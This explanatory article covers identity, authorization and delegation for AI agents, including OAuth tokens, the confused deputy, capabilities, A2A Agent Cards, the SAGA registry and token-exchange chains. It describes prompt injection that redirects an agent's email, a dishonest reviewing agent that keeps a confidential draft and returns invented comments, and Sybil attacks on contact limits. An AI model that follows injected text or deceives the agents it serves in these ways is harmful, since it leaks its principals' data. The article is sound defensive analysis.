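# Identity, delegation and shared task sessions for large populations of AI agents

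## Why does knowing who an agent is not settle what it may do?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by querying a database, editing a file or sending an email. Agents increasingly hand work to other agents, sometimes in large numbers and across companies. The field of agent identity and delegation deals with how an agent can prove who it is, how a person's permission reaches it through other agents, and how agents can work together without any of them gaining more power than its task needs. Most of the field's tools come from ordinary computer security, which has long separated authentication, establishing who is making a request, from authorization, deciding whether to allow it. Because these are separate steps, a system can identify the caller correctly and still allow a request it should have blocked.

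Two open protocols have become common infrastructure for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 according to the Agentic AI Foundation, connects agents to tools. An MCP server offers files to read and functions to call, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. The protocol's maintainers described the July 2026 version as the largest revision since launch, with authorization closer to OAuth, the web's usual standard for granting limited access (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

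Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that each agent publishes an "agent card" with its abilities and address, which other agents read to delegate tasks to that agent. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026); the first stable version came out in March 2026.

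### One report, one reviewer, one recipient

A simple request to an agent can require several separate permissions. In an example adapted from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), a firm asks its agent to write a report from a set of approved records. The agent reads the records, writes a draft, has another company's agent review it, and sends the result to one person, Alice, at a partner organisation. It can process the records on the firm's own machines or pass them to a hosted analysis service. The agent needs a separate permission at four points in this task.

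| Step | Permission the agent needs | What that permission leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the records | Access to those records | Sending their contents anywhere |
| Using a hosted analysis service | Disclosure of the inputs to that service | Disclosure to anyone else |
| Getting the draft reviewed | Sharing the draft with the reviewing agent | Giving the reviewer the underlying records |
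| Delivering the report | Sending the approved content to Alice | Other recipients, other content |

The employee who set the task, both agents and the analysis service are all principals, meaning parties that a system can identify and hold permissions for. Two agents running on the same language model can be different principals with different permissions. A principal proves its identity or its permissions with a credential, and a credential issued for limited use is a token. A token's scope is the operations and resources it permits and the limits it sets on them. A principal's authority is wider than the scope of any single token and includes every effect the principal is both able and permitted to bring about.

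Now suppose the employee approves only one delivery, the finished summary to Alice. The firm's policy system records this correctly, but when it turns the policy into a credential for the mail service, it writes a generic permission to send mail. The agent addresses the summary to Bob. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine, belongs to the firm's agent and allows sending mail, so it sends the message. The credential omits the limits on recipient and content, and as Zhou and Zhang point out, verifying its authenticity cannot restore them. Either the mail service must check those limits itself, or another enforcement point (a component outside the model that allows or blocks each action) must apply them first. Zhou and Zhang's general condition is that the controls must allow only effects that the approved policy permits. Controls that are too strict waste work, but they don't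 give the agent authority that nobody granted, as controls that are too loose do.

### How an OAuth grant works

Before OAuth, a person who wanted one application to use data held in another usually gave it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs. The owner can revoke its access only by changing the password, which locks out every other application too. With OAuth, in Hardt's example, a person can give a printing service access to their stored photos without sharing their login.

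The successor, which Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, had in its sixteenth draft by September 2026, keeps the same four roles. In the report task the employee is the resource owner, the firm's agent is the client, the record store is the resource server, and the firm's login service can act as the authorization server, which issues tokens. A typical grant runs like this:

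1. The agent requests authorization, usually by sending the employee's browser to the authorization server.
2. The authorization server checks who the employee is, may ask for consent, and sends the browser back to the agent with a temporary code.
3. The agent authenticates itself to the authorization server and hands over the code.
4. The authorization server validates both and issues an access token with a scope and an expiry time.
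5. The agent presents the token to the record store with its request.
6. The record store validates the token and returns the records.

The agent never receives the employee's password, and its token can grant fewer permissions than the employee has, such as reading without editing. How many fewer depends on the people who define the scopes. OAuth supplies no scope values; a scope is a list of text strings that the authorization server's operators choose and the resource server has to enforce. Defining "read records" is easy, but "read these forty records, for this report, this afternoon" takes much more work, and many deployments use much broader scopes. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, an individual standards proposal that has since expired, Niyikiza (2026) criticizes today's tokens because their permissions are typically based on the user or service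 account, not the task. A token that lets an agent check flight availability may also let it buy the ticket on a corporate card.

Timing adds to the difficulty. In OAuth, the authorization server evaluates policy when it creates a token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. Hardt and colleagues call this a simplification, and for ordinary software it is, because nobody has to keep policies consistent across every server. But an agent may settle on its plan after step 4, in which case the authorization server allowed its actions before anyone knew what they would be.

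An application also cannot learn who its user is from OAuth alone. Hardt and colleagues describe OAuth as an authorization protocol that lacks the parts needed to authenticate users. For authentication, they point to OpenID Connect, a separate standard built on OAuth.

### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The simplest access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. If a copy leaks through a log file or a software flaw, anyone who finds it can use it as the agent could. The agent also has to send the token to each server it calls, so a malicious or compromised server can try it on other servers.

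Proof of possession solves much of this problem. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) standardises a version in which the client holds a public and a private cryptographic key, and the authorization server binds the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends a newly signed statement covering the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The server receiving the request checks that the signature matches the key bound to the token, so a thief who has the token but not the private key cannot use it.

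This protects against theft but not against misuse by the rightful holder. Malicious code running inside the client can sign with the client's own key, and Fett and colleagues thought there was most likely no feasible defence at this layer beyond keeping such code out. The same must hold for an agent that somebody has talked into the wrong action, because it has the token and the key, and its signature is valid. By default, the signature does not cover the body of the request. If Alice was the approved recipient but the agent writes to Bob, a mail service that reads the recipient's name from the body cannot detect the change from the proof. Fett and colleagues warn that a valid proof is not enough on its own for an access decision.

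### The confused deputy

The misuse of legitimate permissions is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Engineers had altered the compiler to collect usage statistics in a file in that directory, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging output.

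The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. One user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had its license and permitted the write, which destroyed the billing records.

Better authentication would not have helped, because the operating system had identified the compiler correctly and the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. If the compiler refused to write outside the user's directory, it would break a useful feature. If it refused to write to SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to that directory. If it protected only BILL, somebody would have to amend it for each new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to state whether it was using the user's authority or its own, but some applications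 soon needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

He argued that the compiler drew its authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. As a deputy for both the user and Tymshare, it used Tymshare's authority to carry out the user's request. He proposed replacing file names with direct references. Tymshare would give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user would give it a reference to the debugging file. Each reference both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A user with no right to write to BILL has no such reference to give, and so cannot make the compiler write to it.

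### Access lists and capabilities

Tymshare's original arrangement is in the same family as access lists. An access list is kept with a resource and names the principals that may use it, so the system decides by looking up who is calling. Hardy's references are capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one resource that allows particular operations on it, so the system decides by what the caller presents. Computer scientists at MIT proposed the idea in 1966 for machines that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation would have a list of the objects it could reach and what it could do with each. *Robust Composition*, Miller's doctoral dissertation (2006), examines the hazard that separately written programs, combined so that they can cooperate, will damage each other instead.

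*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) credits that dissertation with the working definitions of permission and authority in this tradition. Roughly, permission covers what a program may do directly, and authority includes what it can bring about through others. In the report task, the reviewing company's agent has no permission to send mail from the firm. But if the firm's agent acts on whatever the review comments contain, the reviewer may still be able to get mail sent.

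*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) answers three common objections to capabilities. One is that choosing them over access lists makes no difference, because both record the same information. In a table with a row for every program, a column for every file, and the permitted operations in the cells, an access list is a column and a program's set of capabilities is a row. The paper replies that the table shows permissions at a single moment and leaves out how they change. The table also omits how a request is matched to a permission. Under an access list, a program names a file and the system separately finds the permission to open it, which is how a file name supplied by one party was combined with another party's authority at Tymshare. The paper calls this kind of authority ambient, meaning that the program exercises it without selecting it. Access lists also need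 a name for every caller. Administrators can keep up with employees, who come and go slowly, but hardly with every running copy of every program, so in practice they grant permissions to whole user accounts.

In an object-capability system, the design most real capability systems follow, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. If a group of programs starts with no link to the outside, none of its members can create one. This answers another objection, that capabilities can't be contained because a holder can pass them to anyone. Hardy's later operating system, KeyKOS, achieved this kind of confinement, and other researchers formally verified the mechanism in a system named EROS.

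The remaining objection is that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can revoke it. Miller and colleagues admit that this is strictly true, but the owner can instead hand out a reference to a forwarder, which relays requests to the resource, and keep the ability to turn the forwarder off. Once the forwarder is off, the reference is useless to the original holder and to everyone who received a copy.

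These replies are convincing for the systems they describe, but most internet tokens don't belong to such systems. Miller and colleagues accept that the objections about containment and revocation hold for a simpler model, in which capabilities are like keys that any holder can copy and give away. A bearer token is a string of characters and behaves much like such a key. An object-capability system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, whereas an agent with a token in its working text could paste it into a message. In the mailing-list exchange *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), Karp counted OAuth tokens among the capability systems, but in a class of random strings whose holders get a narrower permission by exchanging one token for another. Gutmann (2015), a security researcher writing in a thread named after the 2003 paper, objected more broadly that one can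 "demolish" any myth with well-chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice. That is too harsh about whether capabilities can work, since KeyKOS and EROS were working systems. He has more of a point about adoption, because the standard Unix and Windows NT file systems, which Miller and colleagues use as their examples of access lists, are the ones that became common.

### What agents change

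These problems apply to any software, but agents make them worse in several ways. The first is speed, since an operator can copy an agent or start a hundred new ones in seconds, and an agent can start others for parts of its own task. Access lists handle this situation worst. If the firm's list has an entry for "the reporting agent", every copy gets the same permissions, whether it is writing the report for Alice or doing something unrelated.

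Agents also choose their steps as they go, whereas in conventional distributed software, programmers fix in the code which component calls which. An agent may discover that it needs a particular record or tool only after reading an earlier result, so whoever grants permission at the start does so before the full plan exists. Requests to agents are also vaguer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts a button click, which leaves a clear record of what the user agreed to, with a scanned invoice and a spoken instruction, from which the agent has to work out how much authority the user meant to give.

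Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, one of the firm's records might contain an instruction to copy Bob on the final report. The model receives both the employee's request and the records as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which sentences come from someone entitled to give instructions. Niyikiza calls the result a confused deputy problem, which seems right, though an agent can go wrong through any sentence it reads, while the compiler at Tymshare went wrong through one field that held a file name.

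The agent must read outside text to do its job, so Zhou and Zhang separate influence from authority instead of blocking the text. The agent may take Alice's address from a trusted directory, because this fills in a detail within what the employee approved. Adding Bob because a document proposes it would widen that approval, which a document has no authority to do. Restricting the form of an answer does not remove the need to check whether its source had the right to decide. If the agent asks a source whether it may release the draft, and accepts only "yes" or "no", a "yes" can still lead it to send confidential data out of the firm.

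Capabilities would help here, up to a point. If the agent holds only a reference for sending this summary to Alice, it cannot follow an instruction to copy Bob. But if the same agent also writes to Bob as part of another task, it holds both references, and something has to keep track of which reference is for which task. Miller and colleagues say that avoiding confusion requires this record even with capabilities. An AI agent may keep the record only as text in the model's input, where an attacker can also write. It is safer to give separate tasks to separate agents with separate permissions, or to put the check outside the model.

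Both remedies multiply the number of principals. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, too many to review by hand. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests and to start approving them by reflex, at which point consent protects very little. Granting broad permission in advance avoids these requests but gives agents more power than most tasks need. Limiting each agent also doesn't limit what they do in total. If two agents may each buy one item for a task that needs only one, they can buy two without either exceeding its limit.

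South judges that existing OAuth methods work well when the user is present and the agents and services are in one trust domain, meaning a set of systems that accept the same authority for identities and rules. The report task extends beyond one trust domain when the draft goes out for review, because the reviewing agent belongs to another company. The firm's authorization server may have no record of that agent.

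## How can an agent prove its identity, and what does the proof establish?

When the firm's agent sends its draft to the other company for review, it needs to know it has reached the right agent. The firm may care which model does the reviewing, which running copy of the program answers, which company operates it, whom it works for, or which job it is doing. Evidence for one of these often doesn't help establish the others.

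| What the identity names | Question it answers in the report task | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Which trained system writes the comments? | A model card, or a fingerprint of the model's weights |
| Configured agent | Which instructions and tools does the reviewer have? | An Agent Card, or a fingerprint of its instructions |
| Running copy | Which process sent this message? | A short-lived certificate or token |
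| Operator | Which company runs the reviewer and answers for it? | A certificate or registration in the company's name |
| Person served | On whose behalf does it act? | An OAuth token that names the user |
| Task | Which job does this request belong to? | A token limited to one transaction |

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws several of these distinctions and warns that blurring them leads to solutions to the wrong problem. If two companies run the same model with different instructions, the model's identity is the same for both. A model card, a developer's description of a model's training data and intended use, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one described. One configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once.

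*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) favors a smaller unit, the instance, which is roughly one user and one history of interaction, such as a single chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them, so an investigator needs to tell them apart.

Many organisations can't yet tell their agents apart. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests. If ten agents share a key, the log can't show which of them acted.

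### A name that the agent states itself

The simplest way to identify an agent is to have it state its name. Web software has long done this with the user agent string, a short text label sent with each request. Amazon's terms require agents to put "Agent/" and their name in that string, according to ConductAtlas's copy of the terms.

A dispute in September 2026 showed how little such a rule can do. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September, can shop for its user but sends no such label. It uses an ordinary Chromium browser, and Meta had announced that its browsing "will appear as your activity" (Search Engine Journal, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant, then blocked Muse on 20 September, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant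 in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said in its launch announcement that passwords go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). Two days after the block, Search Engine Journal had found no independent check of that claim.

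Amazon's usual way of turning software away also depends on names. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists automated visitors and the pages they should not visit. Amazon's file barred 99 named agents from the whole site, but it could not list Muse because Meta had published no name for it. Compliance with the file is also voluntary. Amazon still recognised Muse's sessions, by a method it has not disclosed. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes the method as fingerprinting traffic patterns and calls it an expensive and brittle substitute for a shared protocol.

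A label from Muse would have helped Amazon deal with Muse, but with few other agents. Chan and colleagues had already pointed out that any attacker can copy a name string. A website that refuses agents by name also gives them a reason to omit it. The label is useful for sorting agents whose operators want to cooperate, but almost worthless as evidence against anyone else.

The dispute also raised the question of whose identity counts. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, can shop on Amazon. In an earlier case about Comet, a US appeals court ruled on 4 August 2026 that the shopper, not the software's vendor, accesses the site. The court expressly did not decide what happens if the vendor controls the agent. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, whereas Muse runs on a virtual machine that Meta provides. So the same purchase might count as a visit by the shopper or by the vendor,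 depending on where the software runs and who controls it.

Better proof of identity would not have ended the quarrel, though, because Amazon would still have had to decide whether to give Muse access. Amazon and Meta have since been discussing a deal to do so, and the talks focus on search results and advertising, according to AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency*, which cites Fortune.

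### How a running program gets a credential

A version of this problem arose in large computing systems before it arose with agents. A company that runs thousands of programs on rented machines can't give each one a password, so the platform that starts a program confirms its identity. Engineers call the running program a workload. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed standard for identifying workloads, and WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, is developing a more general model.

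Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply this work to agents. They treat an agent as a workload that calls a language model in a loop, and they name the whole set of functions around its identity the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. By September 2026 the WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with one under the group's own name. For the reviewing agent, the process would go like this:

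1. The platform starts the agent and collects facts about it, such as its software, its configuration and the machine it runs on. A riskier deployment may add evidence from the machine's hardware.
2. A provisioning service checks these facts against its policy. If they pass, it gives the process an identifier made up of the name of the trust domain and a path within it.
3. The service issues a credential that binds the identifier to a public key and soon expires. The process holds the matching private key.
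4. The agent proves that it has the private key, either when it opens a connection or by signing each request. The receiver checks the proof, the expiry time and whether it trusts the issuer.
5. Before the credential expires, the service repeats its checks and issues a new one.

The choice in step 4 matters because many networks contain a proxy that ends one connection and opens another. Proof at the connection is simple, but behind such a proxy the receiver sees the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. A signature on the request itself survives the proxy. The WIMSE rules for signed web requests also require the signature to cover a digest of the content, so the check fails if someone changes "Alice" to "Bob" in the message body on the way. DPoP, the proof-of-possession standard for OAuth, leaves this digest out by default. An attacker may still copy a signed message and replay it elsewhere,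 so each message also needs a short lifetime, a named audience and a unique identifier.

Kasselman and colleagues add a rule specific to agents, which is that the language model must never have access to the credentials. A model that can read a key can be prompted to disclose it, whereas the code around the model can sign requests without showing it the key. They also reject fixed API keys for agents, since such keys work for anyone who holds them, tend to remain valid for years and don't identify who is using them.

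The receiver learns only that a process which passed its platform's checks holds a certain key. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". For example, the reviewing agent can get its certificate and, five minutes later, read a draft that contains a hidden instruction. Everything the platform checked may be unchanged, and the agent's signatures will still be valid even if it follows that instruction.

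The proof is also only as reliable as the issuer. The firm has to decide whether to accept the reviewing company's trust domain, and if it does, it relies on someone else's checks. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual proposal from an Anthropic engineer, extends AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform has a separate issuer for each customer. Once the receiving side decides to trust that issuer, the platform can create new agents without registering each one there. This is probably the only workable arrangement for agents that run for minutes, but the firm no longer controls how many agents can present valid credentials.

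### Agent Cards and the skills they advertise

A certificate is useful once the firm knows whom it wants to reach. To find a reviewer, the firm's agent can read A2A's Agent Cards. Each card lists an agent's skills, its address and how clients must authenticate, and the publisher may sign it. A2A deliberately hides an agent's internal workings from its clients, which lets competitors cooperate without exposing their methods but leaves clients with little besides the card to judge the agent by.

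*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong in A2A when everyone follows the specification. The attacker authenticates properly, follows every requirement and recommendation in version 1.0.0, and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Any attack that still works must come from a gap in the specification, so every correct implementation is vulnerable to it.

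The team used language models, with human checks between stages, to turn the specification into 929 formal statements. From the 283 that describe how an interaction moves from one state to another, they built a map of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. Models then searched the map for missing checks, and another automated stage looked for rules that would block each candidate. Five searches produced 17 different candidates, of which the automated stage rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected four because existing rules already prevented them, and found one duplicate. The map seems to have been essential, since Claude Opus 4.6, working from the specification alone, proposed nine attacks in two runs and none survived the same checks.

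The 11 confirmed weaknesses are best read as a minimum, because the reviewers judged only candidates that the framework proposed. Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3% (11 of 15) and an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses found, so these scores imply a recall of 100%. But the true number of weaknesses is unknown, so that recall doesn't show that the framework found them all.

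The 11 findings include conversation contexts that have no owner and the loss of the original requester's identity between one agent and the next. The finding most relevant to identity concerns skills. In an Agent Card, a skill is a set of text fields (an identifier, a name, a description and tags) that the publisher fills in. The card's signature proves only who published it. A dishonest company could therefore publish a properly signed card for an agent that "reviews financial reports". The firm's agent could choose that agent, authenticate and send it the confidential draft. The other agent could then keep a copy and return invented comments without breaking any rule of the protocol. Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples, found one with A2A's existing protections in place. Adding the proposed repair closed the gap.

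That repair is third-party attestation, in which an outside body would sign a statement tying together the skill, the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity. The client would have to check this statement before handing over any sensitive task. It would also have to get the attester's key from a list configured by its own operator, because a dishonest publisher could vouch for itself if the client used a key that the card points to.

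An attestation would be better than self-description, but it relies heavily on the attester's testing, and the agent's operator can swap the model the next day. Documents about AI systems easily become outdated. Chan and colleagues noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, its published account of the system's properties and risks. Lotfi and colleagues accept that an attestation would not cover what the agent does at run time. The attestation could therefore show that the reviewer was once able to review a report, but the firm would still have to decide whether to trust the reviewer with the current one.

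### A registry that controls who may make contact

A signed card also doesn't limit who may contact an agent. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests a system in which each agent's owner sets those limits. Users register with a central service, the Provider, after an outside identity service has confirmed that they are human. They then register their agents, each under an identifier that contains the user's own, and write a contact policy for each agent. A policy might allow any calendar agent from one company to make contact ten times, and a particular colleague's agent fifteen times. If several rules match, the most specific one applies.

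Suppose the firm's agent wants to contact the reviewer. It asks the Provider, which checks the reviewer's policy, sends back the reviewer's address and a one-time key, and reduces the allowance of the firm's agent by one. The two agents verify each other's certificates and use the one-time key to compute a secret that only they share. The reviewer then issues a token, encrypted under that secret, with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The token is tied to the key of the firm's agent, so an agent with a different key can't use it. The Provider isn't involved again until the token runs out, which keeps it from becoming a bottleneck.

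Syros and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on SAGA. Seven failed at the point the design predicted, including an agent using a stolen token, one impersonating another agent and one trying to register copies of itself. In the eighth, an attacker with a valid token got through until the token reached its limits, which the design allows. With the two agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider on the US west coast, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. The tasks took about 28 to 365 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the language model.

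These tests are good evidence that the software follows its design, but weaker evidence that it would stop real attackers, because the team drew the attacks from its own threat model and assumed that nobody could corrupt the Provider or get past the human check. If an agent shares all its keys with a copy, the Provider can't tell the two apart, though the copy gains no more access than the original had.

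Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom had worked on SAGA, dropped its assumption that the Provider is honest in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They showed that a compromised Provider can skip the human check and admit agents that cannot be traced to anyone, hand out extra one-time keys, or leak users' details. Their strictest fix runs several copies of the Provider and requires enough of them to agree on each decision. It cut throughput to roughly 1% of SAGA's for the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of the throughput, and having agents send it test queries kept about 85%, but both methods detect misconduct without preventing it. They also propose using the strict version only for the most privileged agents. That seems sensible, though it requires knowing in advance which agents those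 are.

### One operator, any number of agents

Another weakness of SAGA's contact limits, shared by most limits of this kind, is that one person can get around them by using many agents. The Provider keeps a separate allowance for each pair of agents, so if a rule gives any agent from a certain company 25 one-time keys, an employee there with 100 registered agents can draw up to 2,500. If the receiving agent has fewer than that in stock, the employee can take them all and leave none for other callers. Syros and colleagues consider attacks with many identities, known as Sybil attacks, to be prevented because every agent must register under a unique identifier. That requirement stops two agents from sharing a name, but it doesn't stop one person from owning 100 agents.

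A limit of *L* requests per identity gives an operator with *N* identities *N* × *L* requests, and *N* is very easy to raise when the identities belong to software. The operator can also escape a bad reputation score or a ban by dropping the identity and making another. Such measures work only if each identity can be traced to a party that can't multiply so easily, such as a verified person or a registered company, and if the system applies them to all of that party's identities together. SAGA's Provider could add up the contacts of all of a user's agents, because each agent's identifier contains its owner's.

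Identity is harder to establish when agents create other agents. Chan and colleagues propose that an instance's ID should link to the instances that created it and any it has created. In one of their scenarios, a user starts an agent to make scam phone calls, and it spreads the work over sub-agents that run on several companies' systems. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID. Police can then follow the links to the original agent, and from there to the user. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit, since police might reach the same user through internet addresses, though more slowly.

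The links are also fairly easy to break. A user can copy the text of one session into a new one by hand, or run an agent on their own hardware with no company to issue an ID. People can lend each other IDs. More reliable tracing would require companies to compare what their users type, which Chan and colleagues would reserve for high-stakes uses. They recommend limited experimentation, mainly where agents move money or contact people. A service might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in.

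That compromise has a weakness if agents without IDs each get a small allowance, because somebody can bring a great many of them and the service again has to guess which ones belong together. I think a service that handles payments would do better to give all unidentified agents one shared allowance. Honest users without an ID would then have to compete with whoever was flooding the service, but the total damage would be limited.

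### Lasting identities and identities for one task

An operator also has to decide how long an agent should keep the same identity. Chan and colleagues compare a lasting ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. *AICID* (2026) proposes lasting IDs for AI systems that write scientific papers, modelled on the ORCID identifiers that human researchers use. Readers could then filter out AI-written papers or study how much AI systems publish. If a paper contained errors or misconduct, they could find the operator responsible.

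The same permanence has drawbacks. An agent that keeps one identity for a year tends to accumulate permissions, and a thief who takes over the identity gets all of them. Chan and colleagues also warn that outside parties could track an ID wherever it appears, as advertisers do with cookies, and learn a good deal about the person behind it. Using a new identity for each task avoids most of these problems, because its permissions can end with the task and two services can't easily match their records. But a new identity also separates an agent from any record of its past bad behavior.

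There is little official guidance on the choice. The US standards institute NIST published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in 2026, but Otsuka and colleagues found that it lists five focus areas without explaining how to implement any of them. Kasselman and colleagues compromise by giving each workload one stable identifier for its lifetime and credentials that expire quickly. The short expiry limits how long a stolen credential can be used, and the stable identifier keeps the audit trail readable. However, the workload can still be tracked by its identifier, no matter how often its credentials change.

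Separating the identities in the table reduces the conflict. Accountability mostly requires a lasting identity for the operator, while the privacy and access problems come mostly from a lasting identity for the agent. The firm could give the reviewing company a new identifier for this one report, signed by an issuer that the reviewer recognises as the firm's. The firm's own records would link that identifier to the agent and to the employee who set the task. If something went wrong, the reviewer could quote the identifier and ask the firm to look it up, though it would have to trust the firm to keep honest records and to answer. Chan and colleagues consider a similar split, in which only government authorities can see who the user is, and note that a database linking IDs to users is itself a target for hackers and overreaching governments.

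## How does a person's authority reach an agent several handovers away?

Suppose the firm lets the reviewing agent bring in a third agent, from another company, to check the arithmetic in the draft. The checking agent needs to open the draft's tables in the firm's document store. The store can verify the checking agent's certificate, but the employee who set the task has never heard of this agent. The employee's permission passed to the firm's agent, then to the reviewing agent, then to the checking agent. This sequence is a delegation chain, and the store needs some record of it to decide whether the employee's permission covers the request.

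### Acting for a person or as that person

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, an agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see both the agent and the person it represents. Under impersonation, the agent's token names only the person, so the service treats the agent as that person. This doesn't necessarily give the agent more power, since its token can have a narrow scope, expire quickly or work only once. But the service may not be able to tell that an agent is involved.

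This matters most when someone reads the logs later. If the tables leak and the checking agent was impersonating the employee, the store's log records only that the employee opened them. With delegation, the log records both the checking agent and the employee it was acting for. South observes that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' actions, which leaves gaps in accountability, and recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. Meta's shopping agent Muse is close to impersonation because its browsing appears as the user's own activity.

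Liability for a leak depends on the law and on the contracts between the companies, but the kind of token affects what each party can prove. After impersonation, the log would indicate that the employee opened the tables, so the employee would have to show that somebody else did, and the checking company could deny any involvement. After delegation, the firm at least knows which company to ask. The employee may still be responsible for setting the task, or the firm for allowing outside help.

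### What a chain of exchanged tokens records

Token exchange, which became an OAuth standard in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service. In its delegation form, the program sends the authorization server a token for the person it acts for and another for itself, and names the service it wants to call. If the firm's authorization server recognises all three agents, it could build up the chain like this:

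1. The firm's agent obtains a token that names the employee as the subject and itself as the actor. It presents this token to the reviewing agent.
2. The reviewing agent sends that token to the authorization server, along with one that proves its own identity, and asks for a token to use with the checking agent. The server validates both and issues a token with the reviewing agent as the current actor and the firm's agent behind it.
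3. The checking agent does the same to get a token for the document store.
4. The store checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the scope, and decides whether to open the tables.

The contents of the last token might look like this, with plain names in place of the longer identifiers that real systems use:

```json
{
  "iss": "firm-authorization-server",
  "aud": "firm-document-store",
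  "sub": "employee",
  "scope": "draft.tables.read",
  "exp": 1796480100,
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "reviewing-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "firm-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the person whose authority it carries, followed by the scope and expiry time. Each "act" (for actor) names one agent, with the current agent outermost and the earliest innermost. If the checking agent had sent only the employee's token, the result would have been impersonation. A token can also contain a "may_act" entry naming a party allowed to act for the subject, which the server can consult before it agrees to an exchange.

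Jones and colleagues require the store to base its decision only on the outer part of the token and the current actor. The nested names of earlier actors are there only for information. If the firm had stopped trusting the reviewing company that morning, the store still could not use that company's name in the chain as a reason to refuse the request. The rule is strict but understandable, since the only evidence for the earlier names is that the authorization server wrote them down.

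The final token also does not prove that each agent agreed to the handover, or show what limits applied at each step. The authorization server builds the chain alone, so a compromised or careless server could list the reviewing agent even if that agent had done nothing. If the firm's agent gave the reviewing agent access to the text but not the tables, and the final token permits reading the tables, nothing in the token would reveal that the permission had grown. The store has to trust that the server compared the two scopes at each exchange.

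### Why A2A loses the employee

An A2A request need not include even this unproved history. According to Lotfi and colleagues, who searched the A2A specification for security gaps, the protocol handles identity in the connection between two agents, and its messages have no field for the user or the earlier callers. That is enough when one agent calls another directly. In a chain, the reviewing agent authenticates to the checking agent with its own credentials, so the checking agent learns who called it but nothing about the employee or the firm.

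The loss becomes a security problem when an agent far down the chain needs more access. A2A lets an agent pause a task and report that it needs authorization. The report travels back through each agent to the employee, who sees a request from the firm's own agent. The protocol gives the employee no way to check which agent started the request, how many handovers away that agent is, or whether the request is legitimate. The service that issues the credential lacks this information too. If the credential passes through intermediaries on its way down, a dishonest one could keep it and use it for something else.

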